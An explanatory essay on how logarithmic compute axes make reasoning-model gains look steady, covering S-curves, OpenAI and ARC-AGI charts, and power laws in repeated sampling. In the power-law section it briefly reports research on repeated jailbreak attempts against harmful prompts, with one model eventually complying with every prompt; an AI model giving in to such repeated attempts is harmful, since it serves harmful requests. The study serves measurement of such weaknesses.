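# Logarithmic compute axes and the rising cost of steady gains in reasoning models

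## How to read a chart with a logarithmic compute axis

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers often plot these models' test scores against compute, the amount of computation that went into the result, with compute on a logarithmic axis. The scores tend to fall along a straight line, which means that each equal gain in score multiplies the compute needed by the same factor. Progress that looks steady on the chart therefore requires rapidly increasing amounts of compute. Some charts leave out the numbers needed to work out how rapid the increase is.

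### Reasoning models, tokens and compute

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and developers bill their customers by the token. An ordinary model starts its answer immediately, while a reasoning model first produces what *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) calls thinking tokens, as distinct from the output tokens that make up the answer. It learns to do this through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that earned a reward more likely. *Think Fast* (2026) defines reasoning models as those trained this way to turn compute at the moment of answering into explicit reasoning in natural language.

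Writing each token takes a set amount of arithmetic. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, counted it for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with about 1.7 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts). For each token, a chip multiplies every weight once and compares the new token with all the earlier ones. After about 16,000 tokens, the comparisons take slightly more arithmetic than the weights, and the total is 3.6 billion multiplications, each with an addition. Doubling the length of a chain of thought therefore at least doubles its compute, and somewhat more than doubles it when the text is already long, so these charts often use token counts in place of compute.

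Test-time compute, also called inference compute, is the computation a model uses while it answers a question or does a task. Training compute is the computation used to make the model, once, before release. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes more reinforcement learning as teaching a model better ways to reason, and more test-time compute as letting it think for longer. A developer can spread the cost of training over every later use, but pays for test-time compute with each question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after the initial stage and from extra test-time compute. Earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data.

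The vertical axis also needs checking. It usually shows pass@1, the share of problems the model solves in one attempt. Some charts instead show coverage (pass@k), the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. The two can differ widely for the same model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, before reinforcement learning, a model had a pass@1 of 3.8% on a puzzle task named BoxNet and a coverage of 34.0% with 1,024 attempts per problem.

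### Three charts that can all show a straight line

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal factors, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. This is useful for compute because experiments often range over several factors of ten, and a linear axis would crowd all but the largest against the left edge. But a straight line means something different on a logarithmic axis than on a linear one.

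| Chart | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis | Meaning of a straight line | Familiar case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-y | Ordinary | Logarithmic | Each equal step right multiplies the quantity (exponential growth) | Moore's law |
| Log-log | Logarithmic | Logarithmic | Multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor multiplies the other by a fixed factor (a power law) | Prediction error against training compute |
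| Log-x | Logarithmic | Ordinary | Multiplying compute by a fixed factor adds a fixed number of points (logarithmic growth) | Reasoning-model score against compute |

Most readers will have first seen a logarithmic scale on the vertical axis of a chart, as in charts of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A chart of it from 1970 to 2020 has to fit counts from a thousand to tens of billions. The logarithmic axis turns the curve into a straight line, which makes the growth look slower than it is.

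Ord coined the name "log-x chart" in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, because the technical terms ("linear-log" and "log-linear") only help readers who have memorised which axis comes first. He complains that the log-x chart makes a flattening curve look like a steady climb, which is a distortion in the opposite direction from that of the Moore's law chart.

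The log-log chart is behind the "scaling laws" that guided the growth of language models after 2020. OpenAI's 2020 charts plotted loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, against training compute. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord read values off the axes and found that halving the loss, from 6 to 3, required about a million times as much compute. The exponent is 0.05, so a tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11% from any starting point. If accuracy means one divided by the loss, compute grows as the twentieth power of accuracy. Computer scientists consider this milder than the exponential growth behind a straight log-x line, but Ord points out that a twentieth power would rarely be considered tractable either.

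### The arithmetic of a straight line

A straight line on a log-x chart has the equation

score = a + b · log10(C)

where C is compute, a is the score when C equals 1, and b is the slope, the percentage points gained for each tenfold increase in compute. In words, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* puts the relation, compute has to increase exponentially for accuracy to increase linearly.

A hypothetical model scores 20% at some starting budget and 80% at 100 times that budget. The budget grows by two tenfold steps while the score rises 60 points, so b = 30 points per step. If C is measured in multiples of the starting budget, a is the starting score, 20.

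Gaining g points requires multiplying compute by 10^(g/b). Because the line is straight, this factor doesn't depend on the current score, so the next ten points require the same factor as the previous ten. For the invented model, a ten-point gain multiplies compute by 10^(10/30), or 2.15, and a one-point gain multiplies it by 10^(1/30), an increase of about 8%. Even increases that look small add up quickly, because each applies to a total that has already grown.

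| Score | Compute, in starting budgets | Extra compute for the last ten points | Place on a logarithmic axis from 1 to 100 | Place on an ordinary axis from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | – | left edge | 1% of the way |
| 30% | 2.15 | 1.15 | 17% of the way | 2% |
| 40% | 4.64 | 2.49 | 33% | 5% |
| 50% | 10 | 5.36 | 50% | 10% |
| 60% | 21.5 | 11.5 | 67% | 22% |
| 70% | 46.4 | 24.9 | 83% | 46% |
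| 80% | 100 | 53.6 | right edge | right edge |

The seven plotted points are evenly spaced on the logarithmic axis. On an ordinary axis, the model makes half its total gain in the first tenth of the width, and the curve gradually flattens over the rest. Half the final compute budget gets the model to 71%, and the other half adds only nine percentage points, bringing it to 80%.

The marginal return, the gain from one more unit of compute, is b/(C · ln 10), where ln 10 is about 2.3. It is inversely proportional to the total compute, C. The invented model starts out gaining at a rate of 13 points per additional starting budget. The rate falls to 1.3 points at ten times the starting budget and 0.13 at a hundred times.

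A chart with a logarithmic compute axis does not show when gains will happen. It can still give the same impression of regular advance as a Moore's law chart, which has years along the bottom, because spending has itself grown exponentially. Forethought cites an estimate that training compute has risen about fourfold a year. If the invented model's budget quadrupled every year, its score would rise by 18 points a year, as long as the budget kept quadrupling and the line stayed straight.

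### Why the line has to bend

A model's score can't follow a straight line indefinitely, because a percentage must stay between 0 and 100. The invented model's line would reach 100% at 464 times the starting budget and 110% at 1,000 times, and it would fall below zero at about a fifth of the starting budget. Over a wide enough range, the true shape must therefore be an S-curve, which starts flat, climbs, and then flattens again at a score called the ceiling. The straight part can only be the middle of that curve.

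Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use an S-curve of this form:

score = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

Here R0 is the score at the bottom, A is the ceiling, Cmid is the compute at which the score has made half its total gain, and B sets the steepness. With R0 at zero, A at 100%, Cmid at 10 and B at 0.602, the curve passes through 20%, 50% and 80% at the same budgets as the invented model's straight line. Between those points the two differ by less than two percentage points, which is too little to detect in a test with ordinary noise. But at a budget of 1,000, the S-curve reaches 94%, and a further tenfold increase adds only about four points.

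Real training runs raise the same difficulty. Cheng and colleagues fitted both shapes to two reinforcement-learning runs and found them often nearly indistinguishable over the range of the fit. They then trained on to almost twice the compute. The run on mathematics alone kept closer to the straight line; the run on mathematics and code began to flatten, and the straight line overshot it by more and more. (Why a straight stretch should appear at all is a separate matter of theory.)

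A ceiling can be below 100%, and it is hard to estimate before the curve levels off. One run by Khatri and colleagues used 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip) and levelled off near 65%. When fitted to roughly the first half of the run, a power law gave a ceiling of 100%, while their S-curve gave 64.5%. This is good evidence for using the S-curve on their data, but it also means that a forecast of the ceiling can depend as much on the choice of formula as on the data points.

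### Three ways for a newer model's curve to be better

A newer model's curve can lie further left, meaning that it needs less compute for every score by a constant factor. Suppose a successor to the invented model needs a third of the compute throughout. At any given budget, it then scores about 14 points higher (30 · log10(3) ≈ 14.3), because shifting a straight line left is equivalent to shifting it up. This saves money, but gaining another ten points still takes 2.15 times as much compute as the successor already uses. For that reason, Ord, in the Forethought essay, does not consider a constant-factor saving great progress on a problem with exponential costs.

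He views a steeper slope more favourably. If b rose from 30 to 60, gaining ten points would take 1.47 times the compute, and climbing from 20% to 80% would take ten times the starting compute instead of a hundred. His example is alpha-beta pruning, an old technique that lets a game-playing program skip lines of play that cannot affect its choice of move. With pruning, the compute needed still rises exponentially, but the exponent halves, which doubles the slope on a log-x chart. He also points to a chart by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that plots scores on machine-learning research tasks against the time allowed. The human experts' curve climbs more steeply than that of any of the language models, all of which date from 2024 or before.

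A higher ceiling matters most to anyone with a large budget, because more compute can substitute for a better model only up to the ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues rearranged training so that chips spent less time idle, the curve became steeper but the ceiling hardly moved. When they increased the numerical precision of the model's last layer, the fitted ceiling rose from 52% to 61%.

These improvements do not always occur together. Two otherwise similar runs in the same study processed 768 and 2,048 attempts per training step. According to the fitted curves, the run with the smaller batch made half its total gain by about 2,500 GPU-hours and was approaching a ceiling of 61%, while the run with the larger batch needed about 10,900 GPU-hours to get halfway but was approaching 64.5%. On a chart that stopped at 5,000 GPU-hours, the smaller batch would have looked far better, even though it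 eventually falls behind.

To see which kind of improvement has happened, if any, a reader needs to compare both models at the same compute or cost per task, so the two curves must overlap on the horizontal axis. If the invented model's successor appeared on a chart only once, at 90% and 215 times the starting budget, it would sit above every earlier point. It would still be no improvement, because the old model's line, if extended, reaches 90% at the same budget.

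### An axis without numbers

Some published charts mark the compute axis as logarithmic but print no values on it. The best-known examples are the two plots in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the o1 model. Without those values, readers can't calculate the slope or how much more compute each additional point requires. A line from 20% to 80% looks the same whether the axis spans a factor of ten, a hundred or ten thousand, but gaining ten more points would take 1.47 times the compute in the first case, 2.15 times in the second and 4.64 times in the third. The absolute scale is also missing, so the left edge might represent a cent per question or a hundred dollars.

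Even the quantity on the axis can be uncertain. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* inferred that OpenAI's training axis counted only the compute for reasoning training, partly because a total would have implied that OpenAI trained many versions of o1 on top of badly incomplete earlier training. Two axes without numbers may also cover very different amounts of compute, even when they appear side by side. A commenter on *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that a company can survive spending tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training, but could never spend that much on each answer.

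If a compute axis has no numbers but really is logarithmic, a reader can still see whether the score was rising at the right-hand edge or had begun to level off, and whether each ten-point gain took about the same multiple of compute as the one before. Two curves on the same axis can also be compared, because a horizontal gap of a quarter of the width means the same multiple of compute anywhere on the chart, though the reader can't tell what that multiple is.

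## The charts that developers published with their reasoning models

### OpenAI's two o1 panels

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 with two scatter plots of its scores on AIME, a 15-question exam for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States. Both plots show pass@1 on the vertical axis. The horizontal axis shows the compute used for reinforcement learning in the left plot and test-time compute in the right. In both, the horizontal axis is logarithmic and has no numbers, and the points rise in a roughly straight line.

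Ord estimates that each unnumbered axis covers almost exactly a factor of 100, and that the test-time dots rise from about 20% to about 80%. The slope is therefore 30 points per tenfold increase in compute, the same as for the invented model above. He found nearly the same climb in a chart for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first reasoning model from the developer Anthropic, but notes that some combinations of model and benchmark climb less steeply or level off below 80%. His estimate is plausible, but he measured it from a picture. It is also unclear where the finished model sits on the curve, because OpenAI tested o1 at its maximal test-time setting unless it noted otherwise, but reports 74% for single attempts, somewhat below the top of the panel as Ord reads it.

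The text of the announcement does give exact multiples, but for generating more answers rather than thinking longer. When o1 answered each AIME question once, it averaged 74%. When it answered 64 times and OpenAI took the most common answer, it scored 83%. When it answered 1,000 times and a learned scoring function re-ranked the answers, it scored 93%. If each answer uses about the same amount of compute, the vote multiplies compute by 64 and the re-ranking by at least 1,000. The vote then gains about 5 points per tenfold increase in compute and the re-ranking about 6, compared with Ord's estimate of 30 for longer thinking.

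Voting also gained little for o1-preview, the early version that OpenAI released first. A vote among 64 answers raised its score from 45% to 57%, which is less than 7 points per tenfold increase in compute. A high starting score might explain small gains from 74%, which is already high on the S-curve, but the curve should be steep at 45%. If Ord's reading of the panel is even roughly right, voting was a much worse use of compute than thinking for longer.

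Voting barely helped on some benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctorate-level science questions, a vote among 64 answers raised o1's score from 77.3% to 78.0%. On the biology questions alone, the score fell by almost a point. OpenAI drew its two panels only for AIME, so readers cannot tell whether longer thinking helped as steadily in science as in mathematics.

Customers couldn't find the missing values by experiment either. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) pointed out that OpenAI had fixed the released model at one point on the test-time compute curve and hidden which point it was. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, predicted many more charts of accuracy against test-time compute, and published one itself three months later.

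### The o3 preview on ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of grid puzzles that most people find easy, but language models had long scored poorly on them. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles. It plotted these scores and earlier ones for o1 against cost per task, on a logarithmic axis that this time was labeled with numbers.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a preview of o3 scored 75.7% at a low compute setting and 87.5% at a high one, which used about 172 times as much compute. OpenAI chose the two settings. It had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, which is why the chart labels the o3 points "tuned". ARC Prize had not tested an untuned version, so it couldn't tell how much the tuning had helped.

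A month later, ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) gave token counts for the same systems. (Its scores for o1 differ slightly from those on the December chart.)

| System | Tokens per task | Score | Cost per task, January 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, low effort | 7,000 | 20.5% | $0.43 |
| o1, medium effort | 13,000 | 31% | $0.79 |
| o1, high effort | 22,000 | 35% | $1.31 |
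| o3 preview, low compute | 335,000 | 75.7% | $20 |
| o3 preview, high compute | 57 million | 87.5% | $3,400 |

The smaller o3 run used 15 times as many tokens as the largest o1 run, so readers cannot compare the two models at the same compute level. One can extend o1's line across the gap, but not with much confidence. A line from o1's low setting to its high one rises 29 points per tenfold increase in tokens and would reach about 70% at 335,000 tokens. A line through only the top two settings is shallower and would reach about 56%. The o3 preview therefore scored 6 to 20 points above the extended o1 line, and some of that difference may have come from the tuning.

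There is a little evidence that o1's score did keep rising. *OpenAI's o3*, an Interconnects newsletter article from the time of the announcement, quotes a list of scores by ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop. In that list, o1 Pro, a much more expensive version of o1, scores about 50%.

The two o3 points also differ in the number of attempts the preview made at each puzzle, which the cost axis does not show. It made 6 at the low setting and 1,024 at the high setting. Dividing the tokens by the attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt at both settings, so all the additional compute went into more attempts rather than longer ones. The score rose 12 points for 172 times the compute, or about 5 points per tenfold increase, close to what o1 gained from voting on AIME. The effort settings of o1, by contrast, change how long the model reasons, so a single curve through all five points combines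 two different ways of using compute.

### How the price of the o3 runs went up and came down again

OpenAI never sold the o3 preview, so ARC Prize had to estimate the price of its tokens by comparison with other models. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted that on the day of the announcement ARC Prize gave a cost of $6,677 for running the low setting on 400 public puzzles. It gave no cost for the high setting because OpenAI had not yet decided on a price. The January estimates of $20 and $3,400 per task work out to about $60 per million tokens.

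In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, which was ten times higher. The low setting now cost about $200 per task, and the high setting, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*, up to $30,000. This upward revision attracted a good deal of attention. ARC Prize's next revision, in December 2025, used the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, and brought the figures down to $26 and $4,560. These are about a third higher than the first estimates. (One row of ARC Prize's table seems to have missed the update. It gives $66,772 for 111 million tokens on the public puzzles, which is the March price. At $80 per million, the run would cost about $8,900.)

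The same two runs moved a full factor of ten to the right on the chart and then most of the way back, although their compute did not change. They moved because the horizontal axis showed price, and ARC Prize changed which price it used. On an axis in tokens they would not have moved, but token counts are also an imperfect measure of compute, because a token from a large model takes more compute than one from a small model.

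The revisions matter for what Ord inferred from the chart. In his January 2025 essay for Forethought, he connected the points of each colour and thought that o3 was probably on a better trend than o1, though he was cautious because the two never overlapped and because of the tuning. In April, Ord (2025) looked at the repriced chart and concluded in a thread that o3 was barely above the o1 trend and that the tuning could easily explain the remaining gap. He described the tuning data as the public test set, but ARC Prize's page lists it as the public training set. His April conclusion depended on the March prices and lost most of its support when ARC Prize dropped them. His January reading holds up better, as does his complaint about the missing overlap, which doesn't depend on any price.

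Ord guessed that OpenAI had an internal version of the chart with both models at the same levels of compute. That seems likely, since OpenAI could run either model at whatever setting it wanted. Customers never got the chance to make the comparison themselves. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, with less test-time compute available and no direct training on the puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At high effort, the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for ARC Prize to put that run on its leaderboard. It got 82% of those 37 right, but ARC Prize warns that this probably overstates its ability, since the answers that came back sooner were more often correct. The preview's 87.5% was a real result, but for a system that nobody could buy. (The price of a given ARC-AGI-1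 score has since fallen a long way.)

### The training-compute chart for o3

OpenAI presented another chart with a logarithmic x-axis in the April 2025 livestream that launched o3. It plots AIME scores for successive versions of o1 and o3 against training compute, and shows the final o3 at ten times the compute of o1. According to Epoch AI, the presenters gave no details beyond those on the graph.

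A second argument supports Epoch AI's view that the axis most likely counts only the compute for reasoning training, not the initial training on text. The first version of o1 on the chart scores around 25% with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. A model trained with that little compute in total would probably do very badly on AIME, which even leading models struggled with until late 2024. This argument is convincing, but it doesn't establish how OpenAI measured the compute for reasoning training, and Epoch AI says that outsiders don't know. A developer may also run many experiments to find good problems and training methods before the main run, and the chart doesn't show how much compute those experiments used.

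The chart also doesn't show the absolute amount of compute. The closest substitute is DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with scores similar to o1's. Epoch AI estimates that its reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10^23 arithmetic operations and cost roughly $1 million. But the two models probably differ in size, and their developers may differ in efficiency, so Epoch AI is unsure how well this estimate applies to o1.

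Ord reads the chart as a rise from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in compute, the first three covered by o1 and the last by o3. That is 15 or 16 points per tenfold increase. As in the ARC-AGI-1 chart, the apparent trend joins two different models, and OpenAI may have improved its training data or methods between them. Epoch AI allows that such improvements might account for most of the progress in reasoning models so far. If so, the straight line overstates the effect of compute, and training o1 for ten times as long would have produced a lower score than o3's.

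Ord puts the slope of the left-hand o1 panel at almost exactly half that of the test-time panel, so any given gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in training compute as in test-time compute. But the slopes alone don't determine which kind of compute is cheaper for a given gain. In Ord's example, reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the cost of earlier training, so multiplying it by ten adds a one-time cost of only about 9% to the total training bill, but getting the same gain from three times as many tokens triples the cost of every answer.

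### Launch charts in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, o3-mini let customers choose how hard the model should think. OpenAI published charts with one bar for each effort setting. They showed, for instance, that o3-mini at medium effort matched o1 on competitive programming problems. In effect, these charts plot score against test-time compute, but their horizontal axes give even less information about compute than those of the o1 panels. "High" might mean twice the compute of "medium" or twenty times as much, and the same label can mean different amounts for different models.

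When OpenAI released o3, it published the comparison that was missing in December, a chart of scores against tokens with both o1 and o3 on it. OpenAI also claims in *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* that o3 does better than o1 at equal latency (the time a user waits) and equal cost. Ord reads the chart as showing that o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3. He finds roughly the same ratio between o3 and its successor, GPT-5, on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. In these like-for-like comparisons, the newer model's curve lies to the left of the older one's by a factor of about three, which is a worthwhile saving but much smaller than the leap that the December chart seemed to show.

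OpenAI's summaries of the GPT-5 results report different token savings. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) claims that GPT-5 does better than o3 with 50–80% fewer output tokens, which would mean that o3 uses two to five times as many. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* gives a saving of only 22% on SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5 scored 74.9% and o3, at high effort, scored 69.1%. The two claims are compatible, because GPT-5 can save many tokens when it only has to match o3 and fewer when it uses some of them to score higher. Readers can see both savings on the full curves, but they can't tell from a headline percentage alone which comparison OpenAI made.

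By July 2026, OpenAI's charts had become much more informative. *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch page for a model family led by Sol, plots scores against output tokens, latency and estimated cost to customers, and includes the previous model, GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude models for comparison. On ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can get in exploiting software flaws, Sol scored 73.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 47.9% with a similar number of output tokens. This result compares two models at about the same compute, which the o1 panels and the December chart did not do.

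OpenAI simulated the costs and latencies on the page from how its models behave in ordinary use, rather than measuring them directly, and it warns that real results may vary substantially. Where a competitor's model has no reported tokens, latency or cost, OpenAI draws that model's score as a horizontal dotted line across the whole chart. The line does not show how much compute the model used, but it is easy to misread as a curve that has gone flat or as a score the model would reach on any budget.

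The choice of axis can also determine whether something looks like an efficiency gain. GPT-5.6 has a mode called ultra, in which four agents (copies of the model that can use tools) work on a task at the same time. Ultra raised Sol's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, from 88.8% to 91.9%. OpenAI reports that adding agents moves the curve up and to the left on its latency charts, since parallel work finishes sooner. But it also acknowledges that ultra uses more tokens, and its token and cost totals include those of every agent, so the ultra point lies further right on a token axis. The latency chart is more useful to someone who needs a result quickly, but it doesn't show how much compute the extra three points took.

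Elsewhere on the page, OpenAI's results table omits time limits that are given in the text. On ExploitGym, which asks models to turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks, the text compares Sol with GPT-5.5 under a two-hour limit, at 24.9% against 15.1%, and adds that Sol reaches 33.7% with six hours. The table lists only 33.7% for Sol and 15.1% for GPT-5.5. Anyone who reads only the table would think Sol had more than doubled its predecessor's score, but about half of that gain came from tripling the time limit.

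OpenAI released its next flagship model in September 2026. In simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. A higher score in about half the time is a clear improvement for users, but it doesn't prove a similar saving in compute, because a developer can also shorten the wait by using faster hardware or doing more of the work in parallel. In July, OpenAI had reported 62.6% for Sol on the same benchmark, so figures from different launch pages may not be comparable.

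### What outsiders can check

OpenAI is better placed than anyone to make these charts, and it is almost the only possible source for the training curves, since redrawing them would require the unfinished versions of o1 and o3, which it has not released. Comparisons with other companies don't help much because, as Ord notes, developers often treat such data as confidential. The main exception is DeepSeek, whose R1 paper includes a chart that Epoch AI describes as roughly log-linear in training steps. That chart gives some independent support for the shape of the training curves but hardly any for their slopes, so a cautious reader would put little weight on a slope that OpenAI published without numbers.

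A developer has inside knowledge of its models, but it also chooses the benchmark, the range of compute and the labels on its charts. Ord suspects that a company that shows neither a full curve nor any overlap with its older models may not want readers to know how well its models scale. A more ordinary explanation is that the company is keeping its costs secret for commercial reasons, which would produce the same charts. In either case, a missing comparison shouldn't count in the newer model's favour.

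Outsiders no longer have to rely on the developer for data on test-time compute, because anyone can pay to run a released model at each of its effort settings. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that benchmarks AI models, did this for GPT-5 with its own index of eight tests. GPT-5 scored 44 at minimal effort, 64 at low, 67 at medium and 68 at high, so 20 of the 24 points gained came from the first step up. The high setting used 23 times as many tokens as the minimal one. It used 82 million tokens on the whole index, compared with 50 million for o3, so a customer who switched from o3 to GPT-5 at high effort would have used more tokens. That doesn't refute OpenAI's claim of 50–80% savings, which concerned other tests and probably lower settings.

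Independent tests of GPT-6 Astra also found smaller gains than the OSWorld figures suggest. Artificial Analysis, as quoted by Willison, found that Astra only matched GPT-5.6 Sol on its general index. On its coding index, with both models at maximum effort, Astra scored two points higher than Sol for about the same cost.

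## Why scores tend to rise with the logarithm of compute

Longer chains of thought, more attempts and longer training use compute in different ways, yet all three can produce a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis. This suggests that the explanation lies partly in the tests. A benchmark contains tasks of very unequal difficulty, and the line is straight if the compute needed to solve them is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over several factors of ten.

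### The score as a count of thresholds

Suppose the model fails each task below some threshold of compute and succeeds above it. The score at a budget C is then the share of tasks whose threshold is below C. A chart of the score against the logarithm of compute therefore shows the cumulative distribution of the thresholds.

Suppose 100 tasks have thresholds spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10,000 units of compute, so that 25 fall within each factor of ten. Each tenfold increase in the budget then lets the model solve another 25 tasks, and the chart is a straight line with a slope of 25 points. In general, the slope is 100 divided by the number of tenfold steps that the thresholds cover. If Ord is right that o1 gained 30 points per step on AIME, the thresholds there would cover a little over three factors of ten.

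The line ends at 10,000 units because no tasks are left to solve. If the thresholds cluster around a middle value, the result is an S-curve. If the model can't solve some tasks at any budget, the curve flattens below 100%.

Even spacing on a logarithmic scale is a strong assumption. If the 100 thresholds instead lay at 100, 200, 300 and so on up to 10,000, the score would be 1% at 100 units, 10% at 1,000 and 100% at 10,000. Plotted against compute, the score would be a straight line on a linear axis and would curve sharply upward on a logarithmic one.

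### Repeated attempts

For repeated attempts, the thresholds follow from simple probability. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and a checker recognises a correct answer. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

probability of success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If the chance of success on each attempt, p, is 1%, the model succeeds at least once about 10% of the time within 10 attempts, 63% within 100, and almost always within 1,000. For any small p, the chance of at least one success reaches about 63% after 1/p attempts. This makes 1/p a rough threshold, but the rise around it is gradual, and going from a 10% chance to 95% takes about 28 times as many attempts.

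A benchmark averages this formula over all its problems. Suppose p varies evenly in logarithm from 0.0001 to 1, so that the thresholds run from 1 to 10,000 attempts. Average coverage is then

coverage ≈ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k) / ln(10,000)

minus a correction that is only about one percentage point at 1,000 attempts, and smaller before that. The sum in brackets is close to ln(k) + 0.58, which is where the logarithm comes from.

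| Attempts per problem | Coverage if thresholds were exact | Coverage with independent attempts | Points gained from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10.9% | – |
| 10 | 25% | 31.8% | 20.9 |
| 100 | 50% | 56.2% | 24.4 |
| 1,000 | 75% | 80.2% | 24.0 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 97.6% | 17.4 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100.0% | 2.4 |

The curve is nearly straight from 10 to 1,000 attempts, then bends before 10,000 as the harder problems run out. The model is equally likely to solve a given problem on every attempt, so returns diminish only because the problems still unsolved are the harder ones.

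### Repeated attempts on real benchmarks

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment on five benchmarks, mostly with models not trained in long reasoning.

| Benchmark | Problems | Most attempts per problem | Check on each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 128 | 10,000 | Answer key |
| MATH (harder word problems) | 128 | 10,000 | Answer key |
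| MiniF2F-MATH (formal proofs) | 130 | 10,000 | Proof checker |
| CodeContests (competitive programming) | 140 | 10,000 | Test cases |
| SWE-bench Lite (real software bugs) | 300 | 250 | Unit tests |

On SWE-bench Lite, coverage for the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, or about 17 points per tenfold increase in attempts. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. On MATH, coverage for the tiny model Pythia-160M rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000.

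Other results came from the flat ends of the S-curve. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, rose from 0.02% to only 7.1% on CodeContests, and none of the Pythia models solved a single problem there in 10,000 attempts. At the other end, Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved every GSM8K problem in the sample except one. The answer key for that problem wrongly gave a gambler's average loss as $3 instead of $3.50, an error that more compute could not have fixed.

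Brown and colleagues also found that models from the same family had curves of similar slope at different horizontal positions. A larger model performed about as well as a smaller one given a fixed multiple of the attempts. The larger model therefore lowered all the thresholds by about the same factor.

### How exponential gains average out to a power law

Most of these curves roughly fit a formula in which −log(coverage) falls as a power of the number of attempts k, a · k^(−b). The chance of failing on any one problem falls exponentially with k, which is much faster than a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference to the spread of success rates across problems. It proves that the average over problems follows a power law with exponent b only if the density of problems with single-attempt success rate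 p is proportional to p^(b−1) near p = 0. A hard problem is likely to be solved once k approaches about 1/p, but there are always harder problems that need more attempts, so the average improves more slowly.

They checked this on the Pythia models' attempts at the 128 MATH problems and on repeated attempts to jailbreak models (get them to comply with requests they should refuse) with 159 harmful prompts. In both sets, success on single problems improved exponentially, as the formula predicts. Llama 3 8B had broken the pattern, with jailbreaks succeeding faster than any power law would predict. This happened because every prompt worked within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no tail of very hard prompts. This exception is better evidence for the theory than another good fit would have been, because the theory accounts for it.

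For Pythia-12B on MATH, the fit has a = 4.113 and b = 0.370, which gives coverage of about 2%, 17%, 47%, 73% and 87% at 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts. The curve is fairly straight between 10 and 1,000 attempts, with gains of 30 and then 25 points. After that it flattens much more slowly than the worked example, because some problems have success rates far below 0.0001. Once most problems have been solved, halving the unsolved share takes about 6.5 times as many attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the even logarithmic spread in the worked example does not lead to a power law, because it has a hardest problem, and coverage approaches 100% soon after there are enough attempts to solve it.

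*DecompRL* (2026), a paper on training models to write code in separate modules, also treats coverage as the cumulative distribution of the number of attempts needed. On a logarithmic scale, the power-law formula corresponds to a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for extreme values. This distribution would arise if a problem were difficult in several ways and the worst of them determined how many attempts it took. That could explain the spread, but a good fit isn't enough to prove it.

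### Coverage when nothing can check the answers

High coverage is useful only if someone can pick out the correct answer from all the attempts. A proof checker can do this reliably, but for an ordinary word problem the user may have thousands of answers without knowing which is right.

Brown and colleagues measured the difference on MATH with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They then tried three ways of choosing an answer without the answer key: a majority vote, the highest score from a reward model (a model trained to rate answers), and a vote weighted by those scores. The method that improved most over the same range went from 40.50% to 41.41%. A correct answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts will lose a vote to a more common wrong answer.

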